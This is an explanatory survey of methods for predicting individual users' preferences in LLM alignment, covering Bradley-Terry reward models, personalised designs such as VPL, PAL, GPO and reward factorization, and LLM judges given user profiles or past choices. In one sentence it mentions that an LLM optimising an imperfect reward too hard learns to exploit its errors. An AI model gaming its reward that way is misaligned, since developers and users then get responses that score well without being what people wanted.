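# Predicting individual users' preferences for LLM alignment: trained scalar reward models and LLM judges given user context

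## What it means to predict one person's preference

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further stages of training. In one of these, people pick which of two responses to the same request they like better, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response they picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices, so the assistant drifts towards what the group likes on the whole.

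Some people want only an answer, while others also want the reasoning behind it. To align a model to each person, a developer needs a predictor that takes a request, two candidate responses and some information about a user, and outputs which response that user would pick. Researchers build such predictors in two main ways. One is to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a response, on a large set of comparisons. The other is to put information about the user into a general LLM's prompt and ask it to choose between the responses.

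### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each request. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. The team then took a version of the language model GPT-3, removed the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and trained the model to output a single number for a request and response together, making it a scalar reward model.

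What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that item A beats item B with probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, the rule becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

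where x is the request and σ is the logistic function. Suppose the model assigns response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73: the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself.

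Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons. If the person in the example did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the reward gap is also larger, in proportion 0.73 to 0.27. Choices that the model thought unlikely move it most.

Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In training, the LLM writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because an LLM that optimises an imperfect score too hard learns to exploit its errors. In best-of-N sampling, the LLM generates N responses and the user receives the highest-scoring one, with no change to the LLM's weights.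 Developers still use reward models for tasks where, unlike in arithmetic, no rule can check the response. *RRC* (2026), for example, trains them on about 40,000 human-labelled comparisons for such open-ended tasks.

### What an LLM judge does with the same pair

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to say which response is better or to score a response. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges as a cheap substitute for human raters, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In their pairwise form, the prompt contains the request, both responses and a list of qualities to consider, such as relevance, accuracy and depth. The LLM writes a short comparison, then picks one response or declares a tie. Their other forms ask for a score for a single response or add a reference solution to the prompt. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed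 with human raters over 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds listwise judging, in which the LLM judges several responses at once.

The order of A and B can strongly affect a pairwise judge, which receives both in one prompt, but not a scalar reward model, which scores each separately. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. Newer models still have this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts after a swap on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 44% for a small Qwen model. Both are lightweight models, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest current judges. The standard remedy is to query the judge in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree.

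For predicting one person's preference, the wording of the prompt is a bigger obstacle than the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues' prompt, which Lambert reprints, instructs the judge to be impartial and "as objective as possible", and it includes nothing about who sent the request. A judge given that prompt may be good at finding the response most people would call better, but that is a different task from finding the one a particular person would pick.

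### One hidden reward function per user

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, give a formal statement of the personal task that fits both kinds of predictor. Every user u has a reward function R_u, which assigns a value to each response to each request. Nobody observes it, and the user may be unable to describe it. What researchers can observe is a set of choices, and they divide each user's choices in two. A small context set is available to the predictor. A target set stays hidden until the test. The predictor's estimate is

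$$\hat{R}_u = \text{Adapt}(D_u^{\text{context}};\, \Omega)$$

where Ω stands for everything that all users share, such as model weights or a prompt template. "Adapt" is deliberately loose. It can mean fitting a few parameters to the user's choices, or it can mean pasting those choices into a prompt.

The score is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in the target set where the estimate favours the response the user picked. Random guessing scores 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the same split, into what it calls reference and target sets, and then uses the personal reward for RLHF and best-of-N.

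Context sets are small, usually 5 to 15 pairs according to Ryan and colleagues. Each pair is ambiguous, because a choice of A over B does not reveal whether the user liked what A said or how A said it. A test on ten target pairs measures one user's accuracy with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so only averages over many users are very informative.

The accuracy of a perfect predictor depends on how consistently users choose. Ryan and colleagues assume that the user always picks the response with the higher R_u. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead gives each person a separate Bradley-Terry model, in which choices are noisy. The noisy version seems more realistic, and it limits how accurate any predictor can be. If a user's own rewards for two responses differ by 1, that user picks the better-liked response 73% of the time, so a predictor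 that knew R_u exactly would be right on 73% of such pairs. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) place the room for personalisation between the accuracy of a model that ignores the user and the consistency of the user's own choices. They guess that this consistency is at most about 0.9, which is hard to check because few datasets ask the same person the same question twice.

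Suppose Ana and Ben both ask how to speed up an old laptop. Response A is three lines long, and response B explains each step. Ana picks A and Ben picks B. A model with no information about the user computes the same difference, d = r(x,A) − r(x,B), for both of them. Whether d is positive or negative, the model predicts one user's choice correctly and the other's incorrectly. Its accuracy over the two is 50%, and neither a larger model nor more data will change that. Training on both choices minimises −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest at d = 0, where the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. An LLM judge without user information has the same limitation, because it gives one verdict for both users. Predicting both choices correctly requires replacing r(x,y) with r(x,y,u), a reward that also depends on the user u.

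*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) quantifies how much knowing the user can improve the choice of response. Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers A to B, and let E be the average over users. Someone who must choose a response before learning who the user is can pick the one that user prefers with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). Someone who learns the user's identity first can do so with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. If 51% of users always prefer A and 49% always prefer B, these probabilities are 51% and 100%. If every user instead picks A 51% of the time, both are 51%, so knowing the user doesn't help. The gain comes from disagreement between users, not from randomness in each user's choices.

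How much people disagree varies a lot between datasets. Dong and colleagues found some disagreement among five annotators on 49% of pairs of Reddit post summaries. Even so, the majority's choice matched each annotator's own on 81% to 87% of pairs. A model that predicted the majority's choice without knowing anything about the user would therefore do well on this dataset.

Where people disagree, a pooled reward model, trained on everyone's comparisons with no record of who made them, favors the larger group's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a model ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning, taken over people and rival responses. Their hypothetical example is an assistant for college applicants. If 80% of its users come from high-income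 families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while the other 20% need the information, the pooled model scores leaving out the grant log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher than mentioning it. The gap would be the same if the 20% barely cared, because comparisons record only which response won and not how much the choice mattered to the user.

### Two families of predictor

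One family of methods uses scalar reward models, which are language models with a layer that outputs one number, trained on many people's comparisons. The pooled version has no component specific to the user. Personal versions add one, typically a short list of numbers that the system estimates from the user's context set, while most of the model stays the same for everyone. This approach assumes that people's tastes have enough in common for a model to learn the shared part once, from many people, and then estimate a new user's preferences from a handful of choices.

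The other family consists of context-augmented judges, which are LLM judges with information about the user in the prompt. This user context can be past comparisons, a profile, stored memories from earlier chats, demographic details, the user's stated wishes, or a persona (a short text that describes the user's tastes). The judge needs no training on preference data. This approach assumes that a capable LLM has learned enough about people from its general training to infer what someone would like from a description or a few examples. Some systems fall between the two families because they use an LLM trained specifically to judge from user context.

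### Three things "new users" can mean

A predictor is of little use if it works only for the people whose comparisons trained it. Barreto and colleagues call prediction for those people on new requests intra-user generalisation, and prediction for anyone in the population inter-user generalisation. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, refer to seen and unseen users. An unseen user contributed nothing to training, though the predictor may receive a few of that person's choices at test time. The term "unseen user" covers three different situations.

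**New people on the same platform.** In most tests, the person is not in the training data, but the requests, the interface and the general range of tastes are the same as in training. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits 1,287 users of PRISM, a dataset of participants' feedback on responses from several LLMs, into a seen half and an unseen half. PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built from PRISM and the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, also keeps training and test users separate. In an early version of this test, the InstructGPT team split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for labellers in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. All the labellers had been hired through the same process and worked from the same instructions, so the small drop is weak evidence about people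 in general.

The user distribution, meaning the mix of people, tastes and requests behind the data, can change when a reward model is applied to another platform. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from Ryan and colleagues' despite the name, trains reward models on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and tests them on questions about arts, lifestyle and society. The information about users also differs, because the Arena data have no user profiles and an LLM had to write personas from each user's history to match the test format. A shift can also change only the proportions of familiar groups, which *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts across machine learning, separates from a shift to entirely new sources. A pooled reward model trained on a platform where 80% of users like short answers would do badly on one where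 80% like long answers, even though its training data included both kinds of user.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tests the case of users whose tastes did not occur in training, though only in control tasks and not in text. It leaves one kind of behaviour out of training, then gives the model 30 comparisons from a new user who wants that behaviour. Barreto and colleagues built artificial users who each like or dislike 13 traits of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. A held-out user may have a combination of likes and dislikes that no training rater had, but every trait mattered to the raters in training. A user who judges answers by something no training rater cared about is a harder case, because training did not reward the model for measuring it.

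These situations can occur together, as when a company launches its assistant in a new country, or separately. A new platform's users may have familiar tastes, while someone who joins an existing platform may want something nobody there has wanted before. A benchmark that splits one platform's users into training and test groups measures prediction for new people. It doesn't test new kinds of request, and unless its makers checked, nobody knows how many new tastes the test group contains.

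## The case for training a scalar reward model

People can often choose between two answers without being able to explain their choice. Supporters of scalar reward models therefore want to learn users' tastes from their choices rather than from a language model's assumptions about people who fit a description. Barreto and colleagues argue that comparisons reveal criteria that users could not have put into words. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) also object to developers deciding in advance which qualities count, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because human tastes are more complicated than such a list.

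An early experiment gives some support to this distrust of language models' assumptions. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) had two LLMs predict how 22 US demographic groups answered opinion surveys. Describing the group in the prompt improved the predictions, but adding 15 to 20 of the group's answers made them worse than predictions made with no information about the group. The LLMs were Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B, which are far less capable than current models, so the result is weak evidence about today's judges.

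A scalar reward is also quick to compute and easy to optimise. Scoring the responses for best-of-64 sampling takes 64 passes through the reward model. A pairwise judge that ran the same responses as a knockout tournament would need 63 comparisons, or 126 if it checked both orders, and it would usually write an explanation each time, which takes longer than computing a score. Scalar models themselves run faster when the user's history is kept out of the prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model that stored a user's past comparisons in its weights was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as one that reread them with every new response.

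Researchers have proposed many ways to make the score depend on the user. The designs differ most in what they can do for users absent from the training data.

### One model for everyone, or one for each user

The last layer of a scalar reward model takes a weighted sum of the numbers e(x,y) with which the LLM represents a request x and a response y:

$$r(x,y) = v^\top e(x,y)$$

In the pooled model, the weights v and the LLM are the same for everyone, so a new user needs no setup. This is the right design if people agree, because a model that can tell users apart then generally needs more data to do equally well, as Barreto and colleagues show. Ryan and colleagues found with real users that pooled models are also hard to beat when a platform has plenty of its own comparisons.

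The opposite extreme is a separate model r_u(x,y) for each user u, trained only on that user's comparisons so that other people's tastes can't distort it. But the model has no data for a new user, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons, which few people would supply. In their tests, separate models needed about 25 times as many answers per user as a method that shared information between users. Training and storing the models is also expensive. Zhao and colleagues tried separate models on only one of their 15 surveys, because covering all of them would have meant training about a thousand models.

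### A label or a learned vector for each user

A simpler way to get a user-dependent reward r(x,y,u) is to put an identifier, such as "user 17", before the request and train one model on all users' comparisons. The model then has to learn from the comparisons what user 17 tends to like. A new user's identifier did not appear in the training data, so it carries no information about that user's preferences.

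*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) replaces the written label with a small user model that it trains together with a personalised LLM. The user model can also draw on text about the user, where there is any. Dong and colleagues test a reward-model version, which they call Personalized RM. It learns a vector for each user, attaches it to the input and minimises

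$$-\alpha \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u) - (1-\alpha) \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u_0)$$

where y⁺ is the response the user chose, y⁻ is the rejected one, u₀ stands for a generic user and α sets the balance. Every comparison thus trains the model twice, once as evidence about its author and once as evidence about people in general. A new user has no vector and can only receive the generic one, which makes the model a pooled model for that person until someone retrains it.

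### A user vector inferred from comparisons

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) computes the user's vector from the user's choices, so it doesn't have to learn one vector per person during training. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads a user's comparisons D_u and outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution q over a hidden vector z. A decoder then scores responses given a z drawn from that distribution:

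$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big), \qquad z \sim q(z \mid D_u)$$

Training maximises the log-probability of the user's choices minus a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from a standard normal distribution (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). This penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users. For a new user, the system runs the encoder on a few of that person's comparisons (two to eight in the language experiments) without changing any weights.

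Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons give little information about the overall scale of a user's rewards, so the learned rewards can be far larger for one z than for another. This is a problem when a developer trains a single LLM to serve all users. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with a number between 0 and 1, the average probability that the response would beat other responses in the data.

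In the original experiments, one dataset had two kinds of simulated user, one judging only by helpfulness and the other only by honesty. On this dataset, VPL reached 76% accuracy with Llama-2-7B, while a pooled model scored 47%. With four kinds of user and the older GPT-2, the gap was smaller, 61% to 53%. The test was easier than real use because the researchers removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed and drew each user's example comparisons from a fixed pool, which works like a standard questionnaire.

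Later tests of VPL have mostly been less favourable. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can suffer from posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore z and the system becomes a pooled model again. Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected response in each of a user's comparisons and reran the encoder. The swapped data describe a person with exactly opposite tastes, so z should change a lot, but in the collapsed models it hardly changed. Collapse occurred with Llama-3.1-8B even on a toy dataset about favourite pets, but not with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Kim and Kim suggest that the decoder can fit much of the data without z because it receives the full request and response, while noisy choices make z hard to learn from. Their remedy adds a training term that pushes the vectors for a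 user's original and swapped comparisons in opposite directions.

The fix may not be enough. Wang and colleagues retested both versions on the helpfulness-or-honesty data, using the original code with two small models. VPL scored 50% and the fixed version scored 51% to 53%. It isn't clear why VPL did so much better in its inventors' own tests.

### A mix of prototype tastes

PAL, the system of Chen and colleagues, borrows the ideal point model from psychology. Each user has an ideal response, represented as a point in space, and likes other responses more the closer they are to it. To share information between users, PAL builds each ideal point a_u from K prototypes p₁ to p_K:

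$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u) \rVert^2, \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, p_k$$

Here f is a learned mapping, and the user's weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. If one prototype represents terse answers and another thorough ones, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point between the two, nearer to terse, and would find some answers too short and others too long. A variant lets the ideal point depend on the request, since the same person may want a short recipe but a detailed history lesson.

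For a new user, PAL keeps the mapping and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. Before the user has made any choices, PAL can use the average weights of existing users. More prototypes describe preferences in more detail but require more comparisons from each new user.

When PAL's designers added colour filters to pairs of images and simulated two groups who preferred different colours, PAL reached 95% accuracy, against 75% for a model without personalisation. The gain was much smaller on real preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Going from one prototype, which means no personalisation, to five raised accuracy on known users only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict instructions that raters follow in such datasets, which remove much of the difference in taste that the model is supposed to find. This explanation is plausible and fits the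 high agreement that Dong and colleagues measured on the same kind of data. If it is right, this test could not have shown much benefit from any personalised model.

### A network that predicts from a few examples

Zhao and colleagues do not reduce a user to a vector or a set of weights. Their method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), trains a separate small transformer, the type of network that LLMs use, to read a few rated responses and predict the ratings of others. Let e_i be an LLM's numerical representation of a request and response together, and s_i the score that a person or group gave it. With m known scores out of n, the network maximises

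$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p\big(s_i \mid e_{1:n},\, s_{1:m}\big)\right]$$

Each training step simulates the arrival of a new user. The algorithm picks a group at random, gives the network a random portion of the group's scores, and trains it to predict the rest. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model to learn quickly from a few examples. After training, the network takes a new user's handful of scores as input and predicts the rest without any change to its weights. Shuffling the examples makes no difference because the network receives no information about their order.

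On the opinion surveys, GPO beat the next best method by 7.1% for US demographic groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries. It also did best on individuals, in a test that covered 100 people from each of 15 surveys, with 30 answers per person, and used 40% of the answers to predict the other 60%. The next best method on the US surveys, an LLM fine-tuned to predict answers from examples in its prompt, took almost five times as long to train. But all of these were multiple-choice questions, and predicting someone's view of gun laws is quite different from predicting which of two long answers that person would prefer.

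### A weighted sum of shared reward functions

Reward factorization assumes that people judge responses by the same few qualities and differ in how much they care about each. Shenfeld and colleagues write the reward of user u as

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

where the functions φ₁ to φ_J are the same for everyone and the weights λ belong to the user. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability of a choice:

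$$P_u(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda_u^\top [\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)]\big)$$

Ana and Ben's laptop question can serve as an example. Suppose there are two shared functions, one that scores brevity and one that scores explanation. The three-line response A gets 2 for brevity and 0 for explanation. The step-by-step response B gets 0 and 3. Ana's weights are 1 for brevity and 0.3 for explanation, so her rewards are

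$$r(A) = 1 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0 = 2, \qquad r(B) = 1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$$

The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that Ana will pick A three times out of four. Two weights per person are enough to distinguish her from Ben. If his weights are 0.4 and 0.7, his rewards are 0.8 for A and 2.1 for B, and his predicted chance of picking A is only 21%.

Training learns both the weights and the functions from a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses and a 1 or 0 in each cell for the user's choice. Nobody labels the functions "brevity" or "explanation" beforehand. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, splits the table into initial estimates of the weights and functions, and further training refines both together. Starting from random values instead made the results much less stable. The data determine only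 the product of the weights and functions, so doubling every φ and halving every λ would leave all predictions unchanged. The individual functions therefore have no guaranteed meaning, although when Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe them, it produced sensible labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

When a new user arrives, the functions stay fixed and only the user's weights need to be estimated. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and has a single best solution. Suppose Ana, a new user whose weights start at zero, picks A over B. A scores 2 points higher than B on brevity and 3 points lower on explanation, so her choice raises her brevity weight and lowers her explanation weight. But we can't tell from this choice whether she likes short answers or dislikes explanations. A second pair, equally well explained but different in length, would help distinguish the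 two. Shenfeld and colleagues automate this by always asking about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. With this method, the model learned as much from 15 questions as from more than 40 chosen at random.

Their comparison with earlier designs used simulated users whom an LLM played, each with two assigned traits. It favoured factorization once a user had answered ten questions:

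| Answers from the new user | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorization | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper describes these figures as win rates over unpersonalised responses in one place and as a measure of how well the model ranks pairs in another, so they are best used to rank the methods. VPL did well here, which suggests that collapse depends on the data and the model.

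The team also compared factorization with following the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an LLM. Responses that followed those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while responses steered by a learned reward won 77% of the time after five answers and 80% after ten. This is the paper's most direct evidence for learning from users' choices rather than their descriptions of themselves, but LLMs judged the responses and supplied many of the preferences in the training data.

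In one smaller study, 28 real volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices were used to set each person's weights, and the other 15 were between a personalised response and GPT-4o's standard one. Volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This result is encouraging because the functions had been learned from simulated users. However, the study did not test responses steered by a pooled reward model, so part of the gain may have come from improvements that everyone would have liked.

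Barreto and colleagues developed nearly the same architecture at Google DeepMind, and report that it compares favourably with models that personalise from examples in the prompt. They also explain, with a theoretical result, why sharing functions needs a varied group of raters. They bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. This bound shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, but not when a fixed set of raters makes more comparisons.

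The main criticism of factorization is about how it estimates a user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* argues that existing methods estimate each user's weights separately, ignoring patterns among other users, and then treat the estimate as certain. After five answers, many sets of weights fit them about equally well, so a system that keeps only one can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

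### Eight methods on three datasets

Most of these designs were first evaluated on their inventors' own data. Dong and colleagues ran the same tests on eight methods, using Llama-2-7B as the base for the reward models they trained. The methods included pooled, separate and user-aware models, an off-the-shelf reward model, and a retrieval method. The retrieval method found the user's three past comparisons with the most similar requests and added them to an LLM's prompt. They did not test factorization or PAL.

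Only one of the three datasets records human choices: the Reddit summaries, from which the team took the five most active annotators. In P-SOUPS, simulated users want opposite things in expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree on practically every pair. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models play the part of users. Accuracy at the largest training size was as follows:

| Method | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
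|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Pooled model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User identifier in the input | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| One model per user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Training a separate model for each user, the crudest way to personalise, came second on both simulated datasets. By also learning from other users, Personalized RM beat this by 2 to 6 percentage points, but it needs enough data to do so. With 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, it reached only 55%, while separate models reached 74%. Adding a plain user identifier to the input never clearly beat the pooled model, so a model given the user's identity may not use it.

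The Reddit column deserves the most weight because it comes from real people, who lack the perfect consistency of simulated users. On that data, the best personal method beat an off-the-shelf reward model with no information about the annotators by only 3 points, as expected when annotators mostly agree. The near-chance scores for retrieved examples seem to count against putting a user's history in a prompt, but Dong and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model was too weak for the task.

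Average accuracy also hides differences between users. One of the eight Personal-LLM users often disagreed with the rest, and the pooled model predicted this user's preferences correctly only 35% of the time, which is below chance. A separate model for this user reached 71%. Personalized RM reached only 57%, although it was more accurate than separate models on average. Sharing data seems to have shifted its predictions for this user towards the majority's preferences. VPL's accuracy for each of the eight users matched the pooled model's to two decimal places, which is what posterior collapse would produce.

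The ranking changed for new users. Personalized RM could not be used, because it has no vector for a user outside its training data. On Personal-LLM, GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons from a new user and 85% with 100, matching separate models trained on the full data. The pooled model stayed at 74%. Fine-tuning it on the new user's comparisons lowered this slightly, to between 71% and 73%, and using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%. So a network trained to adapt to new users can gain a lot from 30 comparisons, while ordinary fine-tuning cannot. Dong and colleagues ran this test only on Personal-LLM, where GPO was already strong, and not on P-SOUPS, where it had failed even for users in the training data.

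GPO's success has not carried over to smaller models. In the retest by Wang and colleagues, which used models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, GPO scored 50% to 51% on both PersonalLLM and the helpfulness-or-honesty data. A newer meta-learned model reached about 70% on the latter. Their own method did best, with 74% to 75% there and 61% to 63% on PersonalLLM. It stores the user's history by changing some of the reward model's own weights. For each past comparison, it updates a weight matrix W inside the network:

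$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction that raises the final reward, and η is the step size. Afterwards, a new response scores higher if it resembles what the user chose and lower if it resembles what the user rejected. The update needs no separate round of training, so the method can take on a new user as quickly as it can read the person's past choices.

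## The case for giving an LLM judge information about the user

Supporters of context-augmented judges think that training a model on many people's comparisons is mostly unnecessary. They argue that a general LLM has already learned the range of human tastes from reviews, arguments and complaints by millions of people, and lacks only information about the user. If the prompt includes "Ana likes short answers and skips explanations", a capable model should be able to predict without further training that she will pick a three-line answer about her laptop over a longer one.

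A developer can also take this approach through a provider's API, without access to the model's weights. Ryan and colleagues point out that a written description of a user serves the same purpose as the user vector in VPL or the prototype weights in PAL, but people can read it. If Ana found a mistake in hers, she could delete the line, which she could not do with a list of numbers. The description also isn't tied to one model, so a developer can pass it to a better one when it comes out.

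The prompt can be short. The one in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) contains a user profile, the request and the two responses. It instructs the model to predict this user's choice, not to give its own opinion or pick the objectively best answer, and to reply with one letter. The model's internal scores for the two letters, ℓ_A and ℓ_B, then give a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}} = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

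This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, with letter scores in place of rewards. The model computes both scores after reading both responses, so unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, ℓ_A can change when A is compared with a third response.

### Demographic profiles

Users can easily enter their age, gender, education and country in a form. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether LLMs could predict real people's answers and choices from such profiles. Researchers were already using LLM judges to evaluate personalised models, mostly without checking whether the judges could do this. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 72.5% on four datasets where random guessing scores 50%. It reached 95% on Reddit posts, 73% on PRISM, 64% on opinion surveys and 59% on reactions to upsetting news articles. The Reddit result means little, because one of the two options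 openly reflected the profile, so the task was like matching "enjoys outdoor activities" with "I love hiking".

The team blamed the low scores on profiles that often contain nothing relevant to the question, a problem they call persona sparsity. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal what they like to drink. They therefore asked the judge to state its certainty on a scale from 1 to 100, and treated 80 as the threshold for high certainty. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right in 90.8% of high-certainty cases and 70.3% of the others. On the surveys, the figures were 80.4% and 60.2%. A developer could use these ratings to limit personalisation to high-certainty cases, but GPT-4 reported high certainty in just 120 of 991 PRISM cases. The weaker GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the surveys when it reported high certainty.

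A control test in the same paper makes the PRISM result less impressive. When the prompt contained only the least important feature of each profile, GPT-4 still got 723 of 995 PRISM cases (72.7%) right, the same as with the full profile, and accuracy in high-certainty cases fell only to 88%. GPT-4 seems to have mostly picked the response that anyone would prefer, and to have been certain when the better response was obvious. The profiles did matter on the surveys, where cutting them down in the same way lowered accuracy from 63% to 59% and the number of high-certainty predictions from 480 to 10.

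Dong and colleagues also gave crowd workers the profiles and asked them to predict the profiled people's answers to 300 survey questions. The majority vote of three workers was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the profiles limited accuracy more than the judge did, in which case a stronger model would not help much. Ryan and colleagues later used the same prompt with eight demographic details from PRISM and found that users' past choices predicted their preferences better. The personas inferred from those choices did not cluster by demographic group, so the two kinds of information seem largely separate.

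### Stored memories

Some assistants, including ChatGPT, keep notes about a user across conversations. Ryan and colleagues imitated this by having an LLM read each past conversation and write one to five insights about the user, each a sentence or two long. If it found nothing useful, it could report that instead. The judge's prompt listed all the insights in chronological order under a heading that presented them as known facts about the user.

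Memories build up during ordinary use, whereas comparisons require the user to choose between two responses. But many memories describe the user's life rather than what makes a good answer. A note that someone has two small children is useful when they ask for holiday ideas, but much less useful for predicting whether they want bullet points.

### Past choices and the reasons for them

Past comparisons are closer to the task, because the judge has to predict another choice of the same kind. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) measured how much such examples help. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each made 100 judgments per criterion and could call a pair equal. Afterwards, they watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers tested the judge on 60 of each person's judgments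 and drew one to eight examples for the prompt from the other 40.

With three possible labels, random guessing scores 33%. The table shows average accuracy over four LLMs and the different numbers of examples:

| Information about the annotator in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and a log of on-screen actions | 45.7% | 49.2% |
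| Past choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past choices, action log and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons probably helped because a choice alone doesn't show why the user made it. For example, someone might pick the short answer because they already know the background. Adding the log of clicks and viewing times to the prompt made predictions worse, even when the prompt also contained the reasons.

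To test whether the examples conveyed something personal, He and colleagues replaced them with examples from other annotators. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the judge had been using information about the individual as well as the task. They recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the annotator's reasons, which reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than without examples. On average, accuracy stopped improving after about four examples. Few ordinary users would narrate their decisions, though, and collecting the reasons took roughly five times as long per item as collecting the log.

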